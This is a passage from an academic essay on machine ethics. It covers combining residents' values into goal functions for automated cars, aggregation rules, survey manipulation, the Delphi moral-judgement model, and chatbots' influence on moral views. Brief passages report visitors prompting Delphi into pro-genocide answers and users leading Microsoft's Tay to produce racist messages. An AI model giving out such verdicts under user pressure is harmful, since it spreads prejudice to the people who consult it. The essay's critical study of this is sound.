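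Each Cᵢ is a cluster of related parameters, such as the severity and duration of an injury. The preference function fₙᵢ turns the level of that cluster into a score for person n. It can be a straight line or a curve, and with a curve a second broken leg may count for more or less than the first. The weight wₙᵢ is how much the cluster matters to that person. Aliman and Kester compare the weighting to an election in which each person divides one vote among the clusters. People have to agree on the list of clusters, the method of adding up and the measure of success, but not on the weights.

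Suppose Ada and Bram each give harm a weight of 0.6 and legality 0.4, while a third resident, Cleo, gives harm 0.1 and legality 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, swerving across the solid line certainly prevents the injury, so it scores 1 on harm and 0 on legality. Staying in lane scores 0 on harm and 1 on legality. The totals are

Swerving: 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3

Staying: 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7

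The car stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian, although two of the three residents prefer swerving. Ada and Bram prefer it by only 0.2 each, and Cleo prefers staying by 0.8.

This is a utilitarian kind of sum, though it adds up the scores of the people judging instead of the well-being of the people affected. Everyone's scores count equally, and one person's strong preference can outweigh several others' milder ones. The sum also assumes that Cleo's 0.8 is four times as large as Ada's 0.2. As in Oesterheld's theory, no observation of their choices could show this. The comparison comes from the rule that each person's weights add to 1.

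Another rule would give each person's favourite option a score of 1 and their least favourite a score of 0. Swerving would then win 2 to 1. Both rules treat the residents equally, but the first gives everybody the same total weight across all the attributes, while the second gives everybody the same influence on this decision.

The list of attributes can also change the result. Suppose it includes traffic delay, which is the same for both options. Cleo gives delay a weight of 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 in the same proportions as before, so harm gets 0.04 and legality 0.36. Ada and Bram give delay no weight. Excluding the delay scores, swerving now totals 1.24 and staying 1.16, so the car swerves. Cleo has less influence over the choice between harm and legality because she also cares about delay.

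Finally, the rule limits the weights but not the preference functions. If Cleo's function for legality ran from 0 to 10 while everyone else's ran from 0 to 1, her view would count ten times as much. Someone has to set a common range, and Aliman and Kester don't specify one.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the preferences of each person and of society as a whole meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and society agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This supports the general form of Aliman and Kester's formula. But the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, and the requirement that society's preferences meet those conditions is itself a claim about how societies ought to choose.

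### Votes, vetoes and products

A majority vote makes no comparison between the strength of Cleo's preference and the strength of Ada's. It counts two preferences for swerving and one against, so the car swerves. With three options, however, majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose the car could also mount the pavement, and the residents rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
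|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | brake | cross the line | mount the pavement |
| Bram | cross the line | mount the pavement | brake |
| Cleo | mount the pavement | brake | cross the line |

Two of the three prefer braking to crossing, two prefer crossing to the pavement, and two prefer the pavement to braking. Kenneth Arrow proved that this is part of a general problem. With three or more options, any rule that respects unanimous preferences and turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking has one of two defects. Either one person's ranking always prevails, or the collective order of two options can depend on where people rank a third.

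Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so designers can avoid it by measuring how strongly people prefer one option to another. As Baum points out, they then have to compare the strength of preferences between people, which the formula does by making each person's weights add to 1. This requirement misrepresents anyone who thinks a value should never be overridden. If Cleo believes that a car must never cross a solid line, the formula still caps her weight at 1, and enough people with mild preferences can outvote her.

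A veto would protect Cleo by letting any resident block an option that they find unacceptable. If Cleo blocks crossing the line, the car stays in its lane. But Ada may find hitting a pedestrian unacceptable, and if she blocks staying in the lane, the car has no permitted option.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* analyses a more limited veto. A group can block an option only if all its members disapprove of it and the share of options that they all consider better is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters. Cleo is a third of the voters, so she can block an option alone only if she considers more than two-thirds of the options better. With only two options, she can consider at most half better than crossing the line, so she can't block it. If the designer lists four options and she ranks crossing last, she considers three-quarters better and can block it. Her power therefore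 depends on how many manoeuvres the designer lists.

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) discuss two further rules. *Maximin* picks the option whose lowest individual score is highest. The *Nash product* multiplies people's scores instead of adding them, so a very low score for one person sharply reduces the result. The Nash product needs scores of at least 1, so for this rule the table uses the residents' scores multiplied by 10.

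| Rule | Swerving | Staying | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with weights adding to 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | stays |
| Sum, with favourite at 1 and least favourite at 0 | 2 | 1 | swerves |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | swerves |
| Maximin | 0.1 | 0.4 | stays |
| Nash product | 36 | 144 | stays |

Researchers can survey people to find out which rule they prefer. Moore and colleagues showed participants three proposals that would help three groups of patients by different amounts, and asked which was the best compromise. When the sum and the Nash product ranked different proposals first, people strongly preferred the one with the higher product. In randomly generated cases, the two rules selected different proposals about 17% of the time, so the choice between them often makes no difference. But designers can't leave the decision entirely to such a survey, because they would need a rule for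 combining its answers. Formal criteria don't identify a single best rule either. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, find many rules with desirable properties for an autonomous system.

### Theories excluded in advance

Aliman and Kester exclude some moral theories before anyone fills in the weights. They say their requirement of formal consistency rules out conventional utilitarian functions for machines that operate across society, because of the impossibility theorems.

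The utilitarian sum conflicts with conditions that most people find compelling, but a utilitarian who accepts the repugnant conclusion has a consistent theory. Anyone who excludes the theory is judging that the conclusion is unacceptable. Excluding it may be a sensible precaution for a powerful machine, but it is a judgement about values and risks. It also restricts which values a society can describe. If a town's residents were convinced classical utilitarians, Aliman and Kester would not let them install an accurate model of their own values.

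### Well-being as the measure of success

Aliman and Kester want a society to decide in advance how it will tell whether its goal function works. They mention people's satisfaction with the machines as one possible measure, but they mainly propose well-being, measured scientifically over time with a scale such as PERMA. Researchers would test the function on simulated events before release and track the agreed measure afterwards.

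Well-being is an odd test for a descriptive model, which is accurate if it matches people's judgements. Suppose a function matches the residents' judgements perfectly, and they care so much about legality that cars rarely cross a line to avoid a pedestrian. Injuries rise and measured well-being falls, so the function fails the test despite describing the residents' values accurately. If the town then raises the weight on harm above what the residents chose, the function may promote their well-being better, but it describes their values less accurately.

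Aliman and Kester's partial answer is that each person's function should express what that person considers relevant to well-being. The weights are then beliefs about how to reach a goal, and measuring well-being is a reasonable way to test them. But Cleo may care about the law because she thinks breaking it is wrong, whether or not obeying it makes anyone happier. A questionnaire about well-being would miss that, or record it as a mistaken belief about happiness.

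They can also reply that a society may choose a different goal. Their claim is then that if a society wants well-being, this is how to check whether its machines provide it. Such a conditional claim can be purely factual. However, somebody still has to establish that the society does want well-being, and in *Requisite Variety* Aliman and Kester propose the goal themselves. In their ideal event, a person or machine promotes the well-being of a human being, which leaves out animals.

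The plan to bring people's moral judgements closer together is even less descriptive. Aliman and Kester's idea that people with similarly good lives would come to judge alike is a conjecture. There is some reason to doubt it, because the Dutch participants disagreed widely even though most were students on one campus, but nobody measured their well-being.

Even if the conjecture is true, the model would become more accurate because people had changed to fit it. Somebody would still have to decide that convergence is desirable and that well-being is the right way to bring it about, because a model of people who disagree does not imply that they should be made to agree.

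### Who sets the function, and how it changes

The socio-technological feedback loop is meant to correct mistakes in these choices. Aliman and Kester's 2022 version, applied to a fleet of automated taxis, works roughly as follows:

1. The legislature passes laws that limit what the goal function may contain.
2. The taxi company fills in the function within those limits.
3. The manufacturer tests the cars for safety and security, before release and throughout their working lives.
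4. The cars act, and provide examples of *counterfactuals*, meaning other courses of action and how they compared.
5. The company uses this information to understand the cars, and courts can use it in audits and trials.
6. The legislature observes the results and changes the law, the company revises the function, and the cycle starts again.

Users set the function themselves only for small systems such as household devices. For larger ones, Aliman and Kester suggested in 2019 that experts, for example from the legislature, could stand in for the public and try to reproduce the sum of everybody's functions. This would greatly reduce the need for surveys, but checking the experts' accuracy would still require at least some of them.

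In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman, Kester and colleagues (2021) propose more specifically that elected governments should set an ethical goal function for automated cars, because they conclude that nobody can write explicit rules for every situation. They examined responses to a British consultation on whether automated cars should ever speed or mount the pavement. Some respondents would never allow a car on the pavement, most would accept it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving.

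Under their proposal, an international body, such as the United Nations forum on road safety, would define the general form of the function. A ministry in each country, led by a minister answerable to voters, would then set the values. The public would take part in consultations and try out proposed functions in simulations before the law took effect. A car crossing a border would switch to the local function. Manufacturers could make their cars sporty or comfortable within the function's limits, but owners could not change the function.

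Reed and colleagues reject leaving the function to manufacturers because cars could then behave differently by brand, possibly in ways society would not accept. They also reject the "ethical knob" proposed by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues, which lets passengers choose between protecting themselves, protecting others and treating everyone equally. Reed and colleagues object that a passenger's selfish setting could kill a pedestrian who might otherwise have lived. This is a good reason, but it rests on the moral judgement that a stranger's safety should not depend on a passenger's preferences.

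They also make safety the main goal before the public consultation begins. They support this choice with an online poll at a conference on automated driving, in which every respondent agreed that safety should come before comfort and travel time. The public might well agree, but the poll surveyed only a conference audience. Putting safety first also leaves open how much delay is worth accepting for a tiny reduction in risk.

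A later British project tried to find out what the public wants. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, analysed 1,502 survey responses about a self-driving bus and held two workshops with 15 people in total. The researchers chose eight factors, including safety, legality, cost and fairness, and wrote 30 statements that respondents rated from 0 to 10. They treated agreement with 28 of these as counting for or against particular factors. For example, agreeing that the bus should swerve to avoid a pedestrian, even at some risk to its passengers, counted for the safety of others and against the safety of passengers.

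Trust, legality and safety scored as the most important factors, and cost as the least. But these scores partly reflect the researchers' choice of statements. Whatever people answer, a factor with only plus signs can't score below 0, and one with only minus signs can't score above 0. Reed and colleagues checked the priorities with a separate ranking exercise, which helps, although it used the same eight factors.

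Survey respondents and workshop participants also differed about the solid line. Survey respondents tended to agree (an average of 7.32 out of 10) that the bus should cross double white lines to avoid a pedestrian. Workshop participants strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles should always obey the rules of the road. Reed and colleagues recommend further research on the difference. Until then, whoever writes the function must choose between following the larger survey group and the smaller workshop group, which had three hours to discuss the question.

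### When the machines change the answers

People can deliberately influence a measurement of values. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists ways to do so, including loaded questions, restricted answer choices, propaganda and killing people who disagree. Participants can also misstate their own values. If Ada and Bram guess how Cleo will answer, they can each claim to give harm a weight of 1 and legality 0. Swerving then scores 2.1 and staying 0.9. If Cleo exaggerates too, the scores are 2 and 1, and the formula becomes a majority vote. According to a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, under common conditions, voting rules can't avoid giving people reasons to vote tactically.

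Some influence is unintended. An evaluator's judgements depend partly on past experience, which soon includes living among automated cars. Suppose Cleo's weights were 0.3 for harm and 0.7 for legality. Swerving and staying would then tie at 1.5, and the car would follow whatever default its designers had chosen. If residents get used to what the cars do and their weights move slightly towards it, the next survey will favour that default. Two towns that start with identical values could end up with opposite ones because their cars had different defaults. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) describes the general danger that feedback between AI systems and society can turn minor design choices into lasting changes in behaviour and governance.

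Baum counts ethics teaching and open debate as influences on people's values too, and considers them generally good, so keeping those values fixed would not solve the problem. Residents who see that cars can cross a line safely may have learned something. Distinguishing such learning from mere habit or manipulation requires a standard for good and bad influence. Baum argues that designers can't derive this standard from society's combined values, because the standard affects what those values turn out to be.

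### Choices that people can inspect

Aliman and Kester can admit that their framework involves value judgements and still defend it, because they expect people to revise any starting point. They also suggest simulating rival goal functions against one another, so that people can see the consequences of their values before a real car acts on them.

This answers a common objection to combining people's values. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing how to aggregate values is a normative decision, and that replacing moral theory with pooled preferences only moves such decisions elsewhere, "often opaquely". For example, the moral choices may be hidden inside a model trained on human feedback. With Aliman and Kester's formula, anyone can see that each person's weights add to 1, and anyone who objects can recalculate Cleo's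 case under a different rule.

But the formula doesn't record who declined to take part, which attributes the researchers dropped or how they worded the questions. People without standing in the first round gain it in a revision only if somebody who already has a say gives it to them. Revision can also come too late. Aliman and Kester repeat a warning by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, about an automatic factory that makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner is bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it. Cars with a faulty goal function could injure many people before the legislature next considered the function.

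A government could at least publish the choices along with the weights, and show what the cars would do under the rules it rejected. In Cleo's town, it would have to tell residents that the car hits the pedestrian under the sum but avoids him under a majority vote, and explain why it chose the sum.

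## From what people value to what a machine should do

Suppose Cleo's town agrees on a way to combine its residents' values and publishes the resulting function. A resident could accept that every number in it is accurate and still ask why cars should act on it. The argument for installing the function seems to be this:

1. The town values V.
2. A machine given V acts as V ranks its options.
3. Therefore, manufacturers should give the town's cars V.

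The first two statements are factual. A survey could support the first, and tests of the cars could support the second. The third is about what manufacturers ought to do, which neither premise mentions. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality kept making this move, reasoning for a while about what is the case and then, without explanation, drawing conclusions about what ought to be. He argued that "ought" expresses something new, so a writer has to give a reason for introducing it.

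The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that a machine ought to act on its society's values, but someone must then defend that premise. Kim and colleagues discuss a strong version, "machines ought to have our values no matter what", and reply that the original problem returns when we ask what facts could justify it. They also cite evidence that people unconsciously favour their own group, even when this conflicts with their moral beliefs. Asking professional ethicists instead would not solve this, because studies have found that irrelevant factors sway their judgements too.

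### Three candidates for the missing premise

A premise that links a society's values to a machine's duties should give acceptable results even when those values are bad. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that prejudice against Roma people is widespread in Europe and that in some areas the majority shares it. Suppose 700 of the town's 1,000 residents score an injury to a Roma pedestrian at −5, half as bad as an injury to anyone else, and the other 300 score it at −10. The average is −6.5, so braking on the narrow street has an expected score of 0.7 × (−6.5) = −4.55, while crossing the line still scores −5. The car therefore brakes in its lane and probably hits the Roma pedestrian, although it would cross the line to avoid anyone else.

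The premise should also allow for moral progress. It should not imply, for example, that a machine built in 1850 ought to have helped catch escaped slaves. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief almost nobody could escape in one age often seems absurd in the next. Their examples are the justification of slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth.

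**Democratic legitimacy.** People disagree about how self-driving cars should behave on public roads. A fair public procedure gives even the losing side a reason to accept the result, so perhaps machines ought to follow the values that a society adopts through one. But a survey is not such a procedure. Voters can hear opposing arguments, campaign and remove a government, whereas the 87 people whose choices produced the Dutch car weights had no authority to decide for anyone else. Talat and colleagues call deriving moral standards from collected judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or object.

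Suppose the town does hold a debate and a vote, and the discount for Roma pedestrians passes. Many supporters of democracy would still reject it, because they think a majority may not vote away a minority's equal protection. In their view, machines ought to follow a society's decisions only within the limits of people's rights. The limits that protect the pedestrian are prescriptive, because they apply whatever the residents value.

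Legitimacy leaves more room for moral progress, because dissenters can persuade others. If the town updated its averages, the car would start crossing the line for Roma pedestrians once the share of prejudiced residents fell below about 57%. Until then, the premise without the limits would require the car to act on the prejudiced view. The same premise would have had even worse results under slavery, because enslaved people had the most reason to object but no vote.

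**Safety.** Aliman and Kester mainly worry that a powerful machine could do something catastrophic if its goals ignored people's moral intuitions. This is a good reason to model those intuitions where almost everybody agrees, as they do about a secret genocide, but it supports following the model only where that prevents harm. The accurate function makes the town's streets more dangerous for Roma people, so concern for everybody's safety would require the manufacturer to remove the discount.

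One could instead call a machine safe if it never violates prevailing moral intuitions. By that definition, a machine that refused to return an escaped slave would have been unsafe in a slaveholding society. Designers may be wrong about which reforms are improvements, which is a safety reason not to let machines impose them, but it doesn't follow that machines should carry out that society's prejudices.

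Aliman and Kester could reply that their claim is conditional, since it concerns what a society should want an agent to do if the society wants to maximise expected utility. But "if you want to catch the 8:15 train, you should leave now" doesn't imply that anyone should catch the train. Similarly, residents who want to maximise a function that includes the discount should want cars that apply it. An engineer can accept this and still refuse to build the cars, because it doesn't establish that the residents' goal is permissible.

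Aliman and Kester also expect a society that uses their framework to undergo "ethical enhancement". For example, simulations of possible futures might increase some forms of empathy, and AI systems might propose ethically enhancing policies to governments. But a change is an enhancement only by some standard, and a society's old and new functions may each score the other's choices as worse. If the only standards are the values that people hold at the time, abolishing slavery was a change but not an improvement. Anyone who thinks it was an improvement is relying on a standard that the description of people's values doesn't contain.

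### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online, where anyone could type in a situation and receive a moral judgement of it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi as a model of *descriptive* ethics, trained to predict what people think about everyday situations.

The researchers trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to predict moral judgements, using 1.7 million examples they compiled from existing datasets and called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most examples pair a short description of an action with somebody's verdict on it, and the rest pair a moral statement with agreement or disagreement. Much of the material originally came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The people who supplied the judgements were mostly educated,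 white Americans doing paid online tasks.

The resulting system, Delphi, responds to small changes in a situation. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The car function would need a separate attribute for each reason to make these distinctions. Unlike the car function, though, Delphi has no list of weights that people can dispute.

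*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, the latest journal version) reports that Delphi's answers were right 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen in training. Three online workers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided. GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its instructions, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. In another test, with 259 situations, the researchers added context to simple actions. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's and matched the size of the change 74.5% of the time.

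"Right" here means that people similar to those who supplied the training data found the answer plausible. This is a suitable test of a description, but researchers also use it for systems that give advice, where it is much less suitable. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers concentrate on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. In a prejudiced society, a model could do very well on such a test by reproducing the prejudice.

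Delphi also gave answers that few people would agree with. It rated performing genocide as okay "if it creates jobs", torturing a cat as okay if nobody sees it, and practising the drums as okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. These are errors in describing what people value, and better training could correct them without settling any moral question.

Delphi's errors about human rights are harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall and with roughly 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have these rights, it disagreed with only 0.2%. They suggest that the first wording led Delphi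 to reflect the world as it is, and the second to reflect what people hope for.

Jiang and colleagues counted every disagreement between Delphi and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence of bias. But if many of the people who supplied the data would deny a right to homeless people, a model that denies it describes their views correctly. Counting this as an error assumes that everybody has these rights. In the 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use prescriptive standards to evaluate what Delphi has learned. They add that the Universal Declaration excludes some people's opinions, such as those of people who support slavery.

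### Does predicting a judgement amount to making one?

The public treated Delphi more as a moral authority than as a survey of moral opinion. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi's makers initially billed it as a "moral machine" and that visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. The website had a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes accepting its terms before they could ask anything. Delphi had received more than four million queries by the 2022 revision.

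Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi is not a descriptive model. In their view, a moral judgement prescribes how an act or a state of the world ought to be, so a model that generates moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the critique, adds that a moral judgement is normative because it ranks possible states of the world by how desirable they are.

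This is convincing for moral judgements, but not for every prediction of them. "Most of these people would call this wrong" is a factual claim about a moral judgement. An anthropologist could use Delphi to guess how a group of Americans would react to a story and still disagree with all of them. A model of Ada's values also ranks states of the world, but its author need not share her ranking.

However, Delphi's answers are not worded as descriptions of what people think. A visitor who asks about ignoring a phone call from a friend reads "it's rude", not "most of our annotators would call it rude". Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model wrote several possible next sentences for a story and Delphi's scores determined which one to keep. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. In such cases, the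 scores function as instructions to another system, even though the data behind them describe people's judgments.

In the 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views from people in many countries since 1981. The survey reports moral opinions without endorsing them, and they say that one can interpret Delphi's output the same way. In their view, the claim that everybody should follow the dominant opinion needs additional arguments, which they don't offer. This is a fair reply to the charge that predicting moral opinions is always prescriptive. The comparison fits the website less well, because people consult a survey to learn about a population, while many of Delphi's visitors asked about the acts themselves.

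The two sides also disagree about averaging. Talat and colleagues describe a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess was almost exactly right. They consider it a mistake to treat morality this way, because an ox has a weight that one can check. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether there are moral truths, but note that someone who believes in them could see averaging moral judgements as similar to averaging guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. Even if there are moral truths, averaging cancels only errors in different directions. If the same illusion makes everyone guess 50 kilograms too low, the average is also 50 kilograms too low, and a prejudice that most people share distorts the average moral judgement in the same way.

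Talat and colleagues' objection about accountability doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. The workers who judged the original situations could defend or withdraw their own verdicts, but they don't control the new ones that Delphi produces from them, and Delphi itself can't be held responsible. If a car acted on such a verdict, the person it injured would have nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues therefore prefer machines with specific safety features, such as seat belts, to machines that make moral judgements.

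When a manufacturer installs a description of people's choices in a car, the manufacturer, or the legislature that requires it, adds the claim that the car ought to act on it, and is responsible for that claim. This may be why Gros and colleagues could list augmented utilitarianism among normative frameworks and also call it non-normative. Their weights describe people's choices, but putting them in a car's decision system means deciding that the car should follow them.

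Jiang and colleagues have changed their position somewhat. In 2022, they wrote that people should not use Delphi for ethical advice. In their 2025 article, they write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor might one day advise people directly. They still defend learning from examples, partly because it reduces the role of their own values, although they concede that complete neutrality may be impossible. They also state more firmly that machine morality will benefit from both learned judgements and principles imposed from above.

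The article tests two ways of combining them. In the first, researchers selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Retraining Delphi on these corrections reduced its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. The judgements still came from the public, but the researchers decided which ones to collect.

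The second system uses ten general rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part and the verdicts that the rules imply, marks which of them conflict, and looks for the overall judgement that best resolves the conflicts. It gives a negative verdict on "mass genocide for greater good". The system did 3.7% better than Delphi on situations that visitors had designed to trick Delphi, and 2% worse on the ordinary test. Users can also see which rule or prediction led to a verdict. A small drop in accuracy is expected when rules override some of the public's judgements. Whether that drop is a flaw depends on whether the aim is to describe those judgements or to improve on them.

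### How people respond to moral advice

The wording of a chatbot's moral verdicts would matter less if people treated them as survey results. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested how much such verdicts influence people. Their 1,269 subjects considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each subject first read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Half of the versions gave an argument, and half named ChatGPT as the source while the others named a "moral advisor". The table shows how many subjects then said pushing the stranger was right.

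| Source and form of advice | Advised for the sacrifice | Advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of at least 43 percentage points, while the argument made no significant difference, so the reasons given don't seem to be why people followed the advice. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant and that any advice offers a way out. People followed the advice about as often whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor, although among those who followed it, the ones who thought it came from ChatGPT gave its source less moral authority.

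The experiment, run in May 2023, used answers ChatGPT had given in December 2022. It covered only one dilemma, which the researchers chose because advice had strongly influenced people in an earlier study. Every participant received advice, so the results don't show whether the advice for or the advice against had more effect.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the influence lasts. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one with deontological principles and one with utilitarian ones. In the first of two studies, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without help. The researchers used each set of answers to score separately how strongly each person leaned towards following moral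 rules and towards producing good outcomes.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own kind of reasoning and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people had internalised the principles. In their second study, the shifts also affected how people evaluated social and political policies.

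The effect in the first study may have persisted simply because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and some remembered what they had concluded with the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas would have better tested whether people's general outlook had changed. The effect on policies is stronger evidence of a general change because it goes beyond the dilemmas.

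These results bear on the first premise of the argument for installing a society's values in a machine. A chatbot that states the majority's moral views as verdicts can increase the majority, much as living among automated cars could shift Cleo's weights. Its verdicts may also depend on things that have no moral importance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the moral conflict the same while varying how the story was told and how the model had to answer. The task format affected the verdict and, in many cases, whether the model blamed the person telling the story.

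Rewording the output as "most people would call this wrong" would make it more accurate, but it might not remove the influence. Jiang and colleagues note that people are more likely to say one should avoid an action if they believe most others try to avoid it. Neither experiment compared a verdict with a report of public opinion, so they don't show how much the rewording would help.

### Guard rails for a machine that learns norms

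Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes giving a machine that learns from people a small set of moral principles that its training data can't overturn. Olson's motivating example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from its conversations. Users fed it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day. Olson argues that a machine without principles of its own has good moral beliefs only by luck, because it would have learned the opposite beliefs just as easily from different data.

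Olson distinguishes conventions from moral norms. Wearing a suit to a meeting is a convention, which a machine can learn only from other people. A moral norm needs *grounding*, which means the machine must be able to trace it to a first principle, such as the worth of a human being. For example, the machine could use the fact that bats hurt to connect the rule against hitting people with a bat to a principle against harming them. If someone on Twitter then writes that a group of people deserves hatred, the machine can record this as evidence of what some people believe without adopting the belief.

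This approach keeps the description and the prescription in the same machine but uses them for different purposes. The town's car could store the finding that 700 residents give less weight to injuries to Roma people and use it to predict those residents' complaints, but not to decide whom to hit.

Olson also proposes a test, adapted from questionnaires that psychologists use with children. Researchers would first train the machine on ordinary norms and ask it which acts are permissible. They would then train it on the same norms with the verdicts reversed, so that hitting people with a bat is allowed, and ask again. The machine should change its answers about conventions but not about moral norms. It should also be able to justify its moral answers from its principles and reject arbitrary exceptions, such as one that allows harming people in a coffee shop. A system like Delphi, which learns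 everything from examples, would likely fail the test.

The test measures resistance to new data, which is valuable only if the principles are good. A machine built in a slaveholding society might have had the principle that owners' rights over their property are absolute, and it would have passed the test by ignoring every abolitionist. Olson recognises part of this problem, and raises the objection that the programmers who choose the principles take the place of God in the view that acts are right because God commands them. Olson replies that the principles should be extremely abstract, so that they depend less on any one society, but takes the objection seriously and calls for more work on it.

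Deciding which norms need protection is also difficult. Olson gives a boy entering a girls' bathroom as an example of breaking a convention, but many people would consider it a moral issue. Jiang and colleagues, citing recent moral psychology, doubt that moral and conventional norms can be coherently distinguished, and they include both in Delphi's training data. If they are right, somebody has to decide which norms Olson's machine should treat as moral. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every action plan against their principles.

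### Collective reflective equilibrium

Another way to combine the two is to revise principles and judgements in light of each other. John Rawls called this method *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less convincing, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together. In the *wide* version, the person also considers rival moral theories and relevant facts. *Collective* reflective equilibrium starts from the judgements of many people, which researchers can collect in surveys, rather than one philosopher's.

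In the town, it might begin with the finding that most residents count an injury to a Roma pedestrian as half as bad as the same injury to anyone else. The same residents may also think that an ambulance crew should treat the most seriously injured person first, whoever that is. The principle that equal injuries count equally explains the second judgement but conflicts with the first. The residents could give up the discount, give up the principle, or look for a morally relevant difference between ambulances and cars. They would then test the result on other cases.

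Talat and colleagues also object that diverse judgements are useful for describing a population but make an incoherent basis for a moral system, because they contradict one another. Jiang and colleagues reply that only the finished principles have to be consistent. They point out that moral philosophers usually start with conflicting intuitions, and that reflective equilibrium is a way to resolve the conflicts.

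Delphi doesn't do this, as its makers acknowledge, because it predicts judgements without examining them. The version with Gert's rules comes closer, but its rules stay the same however many cases they fit badly. Reflection also involves giving reasons and answering objections, and a model trained once on collected verdicts does neither. A town using the method would need meetings as well as surveys, and would have to repeat them when people raised new objections.

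The missing premise would then be that a machine ought to act on the values a society would still hold after this kind of scrutiny. This premise is easier to defend than the claim that a machine ought to act on people's survey answers. It also allows for moral progress, since opponents of slavery can point out that slavery conflicts with principles their neighbours already accept.

A majority's cruel views could survive the process, however. The residents might keep the discount and decide that ambulance crews should apply it too. Their views would be consistent, but the Roma pedestrian would be worse off. To prevent this, the town would have to fix some judgements in advance, as Jiang and colleagues do when they evaluate Delphi against a declaration that forbids slavery. The town could set the weights for dents and traffic violations by survey and reflection, but require the function to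 give an injury the same score whoever suffers it. The car would then cross the line to spare the Roma pedestrian too.

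## Explaining a machine's acts by the goal function it was given

Suppose the manufacturer had installed the town's uncorrected function, which scores an injury to a Roma pedestrian at −6.5, and the car braked in its lane and hit a Roma man. The car didn't cross the line because braking had an expected score of −4.55 and crossing had −5. If the function had scored his injury at −10, the same as anyone else's, braking would have scored −7 and the car would have crossed. This explanation of what the car did is correct, and it is also good evidence against whoever installed the function.

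"The goal function explains the act" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. It can be a claim about people. Aliman and Kester want the function to model human moral intuitions, and a psychologist might say their framework explains why 700 residents care less about a Roma pedestrian. Evidence for that must come from studying the residents. Finding a function that fits their answers isn't enough, since almost any set of judgements fits some function.

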